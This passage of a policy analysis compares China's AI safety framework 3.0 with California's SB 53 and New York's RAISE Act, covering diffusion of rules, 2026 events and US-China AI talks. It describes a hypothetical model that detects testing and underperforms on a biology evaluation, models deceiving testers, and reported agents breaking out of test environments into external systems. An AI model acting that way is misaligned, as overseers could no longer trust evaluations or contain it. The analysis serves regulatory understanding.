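The television interviewer said version 3.0 draws "red lines" by listing what people are prohibited from doing when they download and use open-source models. As described, these limits apply to the people who use a model, not the company that publishes it. They have the same status as the rest of the document, so violating one is not an offence in itself.

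AI safety testing in China is still developing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that China was combining companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, according to a report carried in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Without regular tests, the framework is of limited use to a regulator judging those safeguards.

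The framework can still lead to binding rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI content had taken effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

China has so far moved more slowly on the framework's frontier-risk provisions than on those covering content and ordinary security. In September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies, with a system for classifying and grading incidents. AI Safety in China noted that the guide did not explicitly address frontier risks. The national test standard that took effect that November dropped even its predecessor's warning about weapons and self-replication.

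### The provisions side by side

The table compares the framework with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | China's framework 3.0 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | A wide range, including cyberattacks, deception of testers and loss of control | Catastrophic harm through weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Same as SB 53 |
| Who is covered | Developers, service providers and users | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Same as SB 53 |
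| Trigger | No fixed threshold; grading by setting, intelligence and scale | More than 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million in revenue for large developers | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty before release | None that binds | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report by the day of release | Same, plus registration |
| Incident reporting | Calls for early warning and emergency response, with no binding deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
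| Open weights | Notes that users can remove safeguards; names prohibited uses | No separate rules | No separate rules |
| Internal models | Advice on research and development | Safety plan must cover them; regular risk summaries to the state | Same as SB 53 |
| Outside testing | Encouraged, alongside companies' own tests | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as SB 53 |
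| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None | None |
| Penalty | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The framework and the state laws come closest on deception. TC260's framework lists as an inherent risk that a model may hide its abilities. In California and New York, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can be a reportable incident. The behaviour is much the same, but only the American developer has to report it.

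The Chinese framework covers open weights in more detail than the state laws do. TC260 points out that people can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that its developer can't send a correction to every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. The state laws apply the same duties to a large developer whether it sells access to a model or publishes the weights.

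### One dangerous model under both systems

Cedar, a hypothetical company with several billion dollars in revenue, trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold in the state laws. The model can significantly help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. In many tests, it also detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

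Cedar tests the model with volunteers who attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task. Without AI, 5 in 100 would succeed, and with the model's full help, 30 would. Cedar's safety plan calls for extra safeguards if more than 20 in 100 succeed, but the model gives poor advice during the test and only 8 do.

If Cedar believes the result, neither country's rules will stop the release. In the United States, Cedar would publish a summary that accurately described the test but misstated the danger. In China, it would put the model through the compulsory test of 31 content and service risks. The model wouldn't need to hide its biological skills there, because the test doesn't have to cover them. Chinese officials could ask their own questions through the access Cedar gives them, but a model that recognises Cedar's tests might recognise theirs too.

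#### When the company finds out

Suppose Cedar's engineers discover on 1 February 2027 that the model has been performing below its ability. The company still plans to release it on 10 February. Both state laws will be in force by then, unless Congress has overridden them.

If Cedar is American, it probably has to report the deception. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't apply, because this was a biology test. Cedar could argue that a biology test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, so the duty isn't certain. If the duty does apply, Cedar must notify New York by 4 February and California by 16 February, six days after the release.

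The pathogen skill doesn't count as an incident by itself. If the model had shown it openly during the test, Cedar would have had to mention it only in its summaries of risk assessments, and the state would have had less warning than if the model had deceptively concealed it.

On 10 February, Cedar has to publish its report on the model, including a summary of the biological risk. It can redact details that would help someone make a weapon. Its next periodic report to the states must also summarise any assessment of the risk from using the model in-house.

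None of these reports would stop the release. If Cedar's plan promised to withhold a model like this until safeguards improved, releasing it would violate the plan and could bring a penalty. But Cedar could weaken the plan on 9 February and apparently wait until 11 March to publish the change. The Commerce Department might intervene through export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, though its authority to do so was doubtful.

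If Cedar is Chinese, the framework gives it good reasons to take the discovery seriously but doesn't require it to tell anyone. General cybersecurity law requires companies to report serious network incidents, but a hidden skill in an unreleased model is not obviously one. What happens next depends on how Cedar releases the model.

| What Cedar does | Who must hear about the danger first | Can officials stop it under these rules? |
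|---|---|---|
| Releases it in the United States | New York, and California only later | No |
| Launches a new public service in China | Nobody specifically, but the CAC must complete the filing | Yes, by withholding the filing |
| Updates a service already on file in China | Apparently nobody | Only afterwards, by suspending the service |
| Publishes the weights from China | Apparently nobody | Not under the filing rules |
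| Uses it only in-house in the United States | The states, if it has to report the deception | No |
| Uses it only in-house in China | Apparently nobody | Not under the filing rules |

Only China's rules would actually hold up the launch of a new service. If Cedar applied on 1 February and the filing took two months, the recent average in Beijing, it would miss its planned launch by about seven weeks. The delay would give officials time to find the problem, but the published test would not reveal it. They could also hear about it informally, since large developers usually warn the CAC before a major release.

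Publishing the weights would avoid the gate. People abroad could download the model on 10 February, and suspending Cedar's service wouldn't affect their copies. China's new AI export controls may give officials another way to intervene. But AI Safety in China, which analysed them in late October 2026, described them as "not the end of open weight".

Outside testers in either country might discover the danger, but neither set of rules requires Cedar to give them access. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes *AI Safety in China*, monitors frontier models on its own platform. In August 2026, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. It can study a model after release even if the developer has no legal duty to help, but an open-weight model would already be in circulation by then.

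### What developers give up

An American developer has to spend time on reports and accept some legal risk, but many developers had published safety plans before the law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such plans, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Developers began trying them out in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect.

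OpenAI seems to have written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet several governments' rules. The document is organised around "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI law, but it also has a section on "critical safety incidents", the phrase in California's SB 53. If California repealed SB 53, OpenAI would probably keep much of the document for Europe.

SB 53 makes a developer follow its published plan. How much this requires depends on what the plan promises, and a vague plan is easy to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve plans on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. It also notes that new legislation increasingly builds such plans into reporting requirements.

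Some developers now favour stronger duties. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the most advanced models should now be required to undergo government testing before release. Such a rule could delay a product or force its developer to change it, an effect that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has.

For Chinese developers, the best evidence comes from open-weight models, because giving them up would mean losing major benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that these models put Chinese technology into products around the world and earn goodwill. It concludes that officials in Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

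Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, ten months after TC260 described the dangers of open weights in version 2.0 of its safety framework. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The day after the release, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's rapid advance. China's leaders still supported open release despite the framework's warnings.

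The developers had not solved the problem by making the models safer, either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them on safety.

There have been signs of more caution since. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot made Kimi less useful for cyberattacks. The companies may have given something up by taking these steps, but it is hard to attribute them to the framework. AI Safety in China reported the staged release of GLM-5.3 four days before version 3.0 of the framework came out. Moonshot's change became public in October, after the new framework but also after months of pressure from the CAC over unsafe applications. Commercial and reputational worries could explain both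 steps.

The framework therefore fails the cost check. It shows Chinese developers what worries officials, but its frontier-risk provisions don't require them to give up a capability, a release date or the open publication of a model. SB 53 passes only weakly. A large American developer must disclose some information about incidents and faces legal consequences if it breaks its published safety plan, but it can still release a model as dangerous as Cedar's.

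## Why the rules resemble each other

China's safety framework and the American state laws name many of the same dangers, although neither requires leading developers to give up much. If one government borrowed ideas from the other, its officials must at least be keeping track of the other's rules. But governments can also arrive at similar rules separately because they are responding to the same circumstances, like the people in the sociologist Max Weber's example who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain.

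Social scientists call the difficulty of telling these cases apart "Galton's problem." In the late 1880s, the statistician Francis Galton questioned a comparison of marriage customs in different societies because some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source. Counting each society separately would then exaggerate the evidence.

### Diffusion and common shocks

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguish four ways it can happen:

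- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere.
- Imitation: a government copies another that it wants to resemble, whether or not the policy works.
- Competition: a government responds to a foreign policy that could cost it business or influence.
- Coercion: another government puts pressure on it, for example by threatening sanctions.

Shipan and Volden examined smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence that policies spread through learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. Larger cities were better at learning from others and less susceptible to the other three mechanisms. If countries follow the same pattern, learning is the most likely way for AI rules to spread between the US and China, though American cities have much less reason to distrust each other.

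With hundreds of cities, researchers can separate the mechanisms statistically. With two countries, an analyst has to look for the traces each would leave.

| Explanation | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Learning | Officials cite the other country's results and adopt the parts that worked |
| Imitation | A similar name or form appears before anyone knows whether it works |
| Competition | A change soon follows the rival's, and officials justify it by markets or influence |
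| Coercion | A threat or legal demand comes before the change |
| Common shock | Both governments act soon after the same event and address the harm it revealed |

More than one explanation can be true. After a shock, officials may look for a foreign law to copy, and two governments may both learn from the same third party.

### What 44 policy documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The researchers read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two researchers then independently graded how far the countries agreed in each category and settled their differences by discussion.

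| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | New governance bodies and rules, technical measures such as labels, evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing or registration |
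| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

The two countries overlapped at least moderately on seven of the eight risks, but on only eight of the 13 approaches. This pattern fits better with two governments reading similar research about the dangers and then using their own legal tools than with one copying the other's rules. If one had copied the other, we would expect more agreement on approaches, because a copied law would include its methods. Two of the approaches with weak overlap, risk assessments and disclosure, later became the core of California's SB 53.

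Even a moderate overlap can hide large differences. For example, both countries' documents mentioned chemical hazards, but CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, tested for them as forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 order focused on how much AI would help someone make a weapon, beyond what the internet already offers.

The sample also has gaps. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, including many from Biden's now-revoked order. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded state and provincial policies, so they would have left out SB 53 even if it had existed at the time. They also excluded international declarations and did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. They were looking for promising subjects for dialogue and did not test why the overlaps arose.

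### How company safety plans reached China

The best evidence of learning concerns companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety plans in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish such plans and to set thresholds for severe risks. Three Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, made their own commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT, a Chinese state think tank. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models and be more open with outsiders. CAICT asked them to report on their progress by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and openly pointed them to American examples, the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Concordia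 AI observed that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis than these did on critical risk thresholds, which are the part of a safety plan most likely to stop a release.

A Chinese framework with such thresholds followed in July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's further development or release. Two of the tests the framework recommends for biological risk, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, come from American researchers. The laboratory then applied the framework to seven areas of risk, including cyber offence and strategic deception, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

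DeepSeek published its own risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek compares each new model with its competitors in four areas of risk and places it in one of three tiers:

- L1: The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish its weights under standard procedures.
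- L2: The model at least matches the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without external safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3: The model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents a safety margin below the red lines.

These tiers depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on a test of cyber skills, while the best open-weight model scores 55 and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek's model is then L2. If another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek's precautions under the policy therefore depend on its rivals' products, but not on the rules those rivals follow.

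American legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that they also built on company plans. The state laws and voluntary practice in China therefore both draw on American companies' plans. Those plans cannot explain China's compulsory filing system, because the CAC issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its plan.

### Summits, experts and European law

In November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The declaration gave them a common description of frontier risk before TC260 or any state legislature had written rules on it. Their positions diverged at later summits. China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul, and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement that China signed in February 2025.

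Researchers have kept closer contact. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that AI systems should not copy themselves or deceive regulators, among other red lines. Researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing later cited one of these meetings, along with warnings from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, when they explained the first version of TC260's framework in a Chinese security journal. Both governments have also nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

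One of China's nominees, Zeng Yi, also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with colleagues from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as British and French organisations. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. An American company's safety plan might give much the same advice.

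It is harder to show that such work changes official rules. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that many of China's academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy. In July 2026, the Chinese legal scholars Liu and Li published a survey of the new American bills, four days after House members introduced two of them. They called American legislation a strong indicator of where the rest of the world was heading and set out to draw lessons for China. But their article also covered the European Union (EU), Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and it appeared too recently to have had much effect on Chinese law.

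The China AI Safety and Development Association may also be a case of imitation. Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment linked the launch to China's more concrete discussion of catastrophic risk. But Concordia AI said the association's domestic mandate, relationship with the government and ability to test models were still unclear.

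European law comes closest to coercion, although it applies to companies rather than to either government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's new policy covers nearly the same four, and its title uses the EU's term "systemic risk", which OpenAI has also adopted. A company with European customers can save effort by using the same document everywhere, so that document may resemble a rival's even if neither company's home government asked for one.

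Competition could also make the rules similar. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China links China's tighter rules and willingness to slow releases to a long contest over whose AI systems developing countries use and who sets the global rules. That would explain why China wants credible safety rules, but not why it would choose provisions like California's. Competition can also push governments to loosen their rules, so competition alone does not predict similar rules.

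### The shocks of 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 decision to restrict Mythos and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provide a rough natural experiment. If common shocks explain the similarities between the rules, both governments should have acted soon afterwards to address the dangers these events revealed.

| Measure | Preceding event | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| US order on early access to models, 2 June | Mythos | The order selects models by their cyber skills |
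| US limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Reported way around their safeguards | The directive names the models |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Hugging Face | Liu and Li call the break-in its direct trigger |
| China's safety framework 3.0, 14 September | Both | A text box describes a similar break-in |
| China's proposed controls on exporting AI cyber tools, October | Both, and stronger Chinese models | The proposal covers malicious code and the discovery of vulnerabilities |

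The text box in version 3.0 contains the clearest apparent Chinese reference to the July break-in. Citing industry reports, TC260 writes that models trying to improve their test scores have exploited flaws in their environment, broken out of isolation and intruded into real external systems. TC260 doesn't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but the description closely matches the break-in. In a second box, it warns that advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated cyberattacks and got past the limits of their test environments.

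Chinese policy paid less attention to some AI dangers in 2025 than in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in late 2025 that the government's arms control white paper had discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology did not yet consider loss of control urgent. By September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China was warning about loss of control and biological risks from AI, according to *AI Safety in China*.

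However, China's interest in frontier risk predates the shocks. TC260 had covered it since the first version of the framework, and another yearly update was probably due in September anyway. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai was his first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI, but he had raised a similar concern about future technologies in January, before Mythos. The shocks probably changed the new framework's emphasis and examples more than its basic approach.

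Some American proposals also predate the Hugging Face break-in. The draft Great American AI Act, which includes safety plans and audits, came out weeks before it. The AI Kill Switch Act fits the shock explanation better, because it concentrates on shutting down systems that escape control.

A proper natural experiment would also need a similar country that the shocks had not reached, and none exists, but other governments' responses are still a useful comparison. Liu and Li report that on 29 June, after Mythos, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Those rules are not about frontier models, so the delay does not directly contradict the shock explanation. In July, Japan drafted plans to use advanced AI to defend against cyberattacks, so the same news could apparently lead governments to strengthen their defences instead of restricting developers.

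American companies made the models involved in both events, so officials in Washington had to worry about those companies losing control of a model or letting foreigners misuse it. For Chinese officials, the models were also evidence of what a rival could do. This makes it hard to separate a shared response to danger from competition.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Several explanations apply to a smaller case, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The Chinese company said it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks so it could test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason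 for delaying weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

The arrangement resembled Anthropic's limited release of Mythos four months earlier, which suggests that Z.ai learned from Anthropic or imitated it. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting vulnerabilities. Z.ai borrowed the idea of trusted partners without giving up open release, and the weights were publicly available by October.

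The model's own abilities may explain the delay without any foreign influence. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor. Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. A month earlier, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, could not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Chinese developers may therefore have had less reason to hold back weights before August.

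Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. On this account, each country acts when its own models become dangerous enough, and China acts later because its models reach that point later. The delay between American and Chinese measures would then look like copying even if neither country had paid attention to the other.

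Pressure from home or abroad could also have contributed to the delay. The CAC had been running a campaign against unsafe AI applications since April, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about the dangers of such models on 17 August, but Z.ai had already announced the delay. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, since warning about a model's hacking skills advertises its capabilities.

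### How much direct borrowing is left

Without the 2026 shocks, both countries would still have had documents naming weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of that similarity plausibly comes from company plans, scientific meetings and the Bletchley Declaration. The rules that neither the shocks nor these sources explain look much less alike. China's filing system grew out of its earlier rules on algorithms and online content. Its plans for AI emergencies follow the same four phases as its response to earthquakes and epidemics, from prevention to recovery. The American state laws rely on companies to publish plans and on attorneys general for enforcement.

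One government may still have borrowed two features directly from the other. One is the compute threshold. In September 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 proposed registering AI systems above such a threshold, 11 months after Biden's order had set one for reporting. But TC260 could instead have taken the idea from the EU's AI law, which also uses a compute threshold and had taken effect the month before. TC260 didn't specify a number, which might have indicated the source.

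Export controls are the other possible case of learning or competition. The US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). The timing would fit either explanation, but China also had its own precedent. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

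The evidence mostly shows Chinese companies and institutes learning from American companies. It shows that influential people in China know what American developers promise, but not that Chinese officials rely on those promises. There is much less evidence that American legislators have studied Chinese rules to copy them.

Shared sources also make it harder to check whether each country's restraint is conditional on the other's. If the leading American developers abandoned their safety plans, American legislators might relax laws built on those plans, and Chinese companies might drop commitments modelled on them. If so, standards would fall in both countries within a few months because both had relied on the same plans, but an observer might conclude that each country had kept its standards only because the other did.

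## Whether either government adjusts its rules to the other's

Chinese companies and research institutes have learned from American safety plans, but Washington and Beijing could still set their rules without regard to each other. The awareness check requires officials on both sides to count on the other country's restraint, and the conditionality check requires that they would change their rules if the other country changed its own. More evidence on both points comes from 2026 than from earlier years, because Trump and Xi had met three times by the end of November and their governments had begun talks on AI.

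### The 2026 summits

The first of the three meetings was in Beijing in May. Before it, the two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue on AI safety, according to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

The dialogue began only in September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held it during a round of trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts. It was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but the two governments had held a separate one in 2024, under Biden.

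Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments agreed to hold another session in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that surpass people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), like the State Council's announcement, uses "artificial intelligence" instead.

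The announced terms on AI do not limit models or commit either government to keep or change a domestic rule. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped and broke into an American network, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, but it has not promised to test the model beforehand. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

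In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each government could learn from such an exchange how seriously the other tests its models. However, Bessent had no federal testing requirement to offer in return for a Chinese one. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

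Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By his account, this goes further than a 2024 understanding that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. But neither country gives up much unless it was planning to let an AI system start a major operation on its own. The agreement also does not cover how companies develop or release models.

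It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither a session nor an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The race argument in Washington and Beijing

Trump publicly rejected new restrictions in September. Two days before his White House talks with Xi, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. On the day of the talks, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that the Department of Justice could prosecute anyone who used AI to cause harm. Hours later, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits. But Xi was stating a goal,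 and one of his main requests that week was for looser American controls on chips.

The American case against regulation is that rules slow developers down, China will not slow its own as much, and whoever leads in AI will gain lasting military and economic advantages. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If all three claims are true, an American safety rule helps China.

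China's filing system can delay the launch of a public AI service, but it hardly covers the frontier risks that American safety rules address.

It is also easy to exaggerate how much American rules would reduce the country's lead over China. McGuire, who favours a tough policy towards China, estimated in 2026 that China was eight months behind. He attributed much of the American advantage to chips, predicting that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power that year as American companies had. If the government made every American developer wait 30 days before a release, the gap would shrink from about eight months to seven and stay there unless the wait also slowed work on the next model. If the lead were only one month, the same rule could eliminate it.

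Some American developers slowed down anyway. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Leading companies can evidently slow down alone for a time, though Amodei's warning suggests that they might not do so indefinitely.

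In China, fear of losing the race seems to have a different effect. McGuire argues that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using dangerous models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies tried to build their own versions of Mythos after Anthropic announced it. Chinese officials also object to American chip controls. Roytburg describes a similar complaint from Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation. Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Objecting to foreign restrictions gives Chinese leaders no particular reason to relax their own controls on companies, which also serve political purposes.

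Some influential Chinese writing treats the danger of AI as a reason for restraint in itself. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative. A threat to human survival would justify Chinese safety rules whatever Washington did, so the essay fits harmony better than a tacit bargain.

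Officials in both countries watch each other's models, chips and export controls, but there is little sign that they count on each other's safety rules. When Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, he was relying on Beijing not to propose new limits, rather than on its safety rules. The awareness check therefore fails on the public evidence, although private assessments could differ.

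### What happened when one side changed its rules

Trump's decision to revoke Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025 is the best test so far of whether Chinese rules depend on American ones. If China had kept its rules in return for Biden's, Chinese officials would have had a reason to relax them. They kept the compulsory filing system, and in September TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control to its safety framework. In November, the new national test standard did drop its predecessor's warning about weapons and self-replication, but no official seems to have linked the change to Washington.

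Changes in China had no obvious effect on American federal policy either. Three months after TC260 strengthened its framework, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. California and New York enacted their laws that autumn and winter, but both laws had domestic origins.

The official explanations also show no sign of a bargain. No known law, order or official explanation in either country cites the other's safety rules as a reason to keep its own.

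These cases do not rule out conditional restraint. Chinese officials may have thought Biden's order too weak to be worth matching, in which case they lost little when Trump revoked it. They might respond if Washington introduced or dropped a much more demanding rule, such as mandatory testing before release. So far, though, each government has mostly kept to its own policy when the other changed its rules.

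### Limits on exporting AI models

Export controls are the most likely exception, since both governments moved to restrict foreign access to advanced models within a few months. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China, described the Chinese plans in July as "mirroring" the American directive on Anthropic's models. The main events of 2026 were:

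- June: China introduces rules that restrict outbound investment and expand its export controls.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- June to early July: Chinese officials discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts its directive.
- 16 October: China's commerce and science ministries publish draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies must register exports of these technologies from the same day.
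- 15 November: The public comment period in China ends.
- 16 November: The Commerce Department tightens limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

It is hard to tell whether the American directive prompted the Chinese talks. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that the talks had taken place over the previous month, so they could have started shortly before or after the directive. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to concern about American models like Mythos. By then China also had capable models to protect. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

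#### What the Chinese draft would restrict

China would add the 40 technologies to an existing catalogue. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated an earlier version, the catalogue has two parts. Companies may not export technologies in the first part, and they need official approval to export those in the second, which is much longer.

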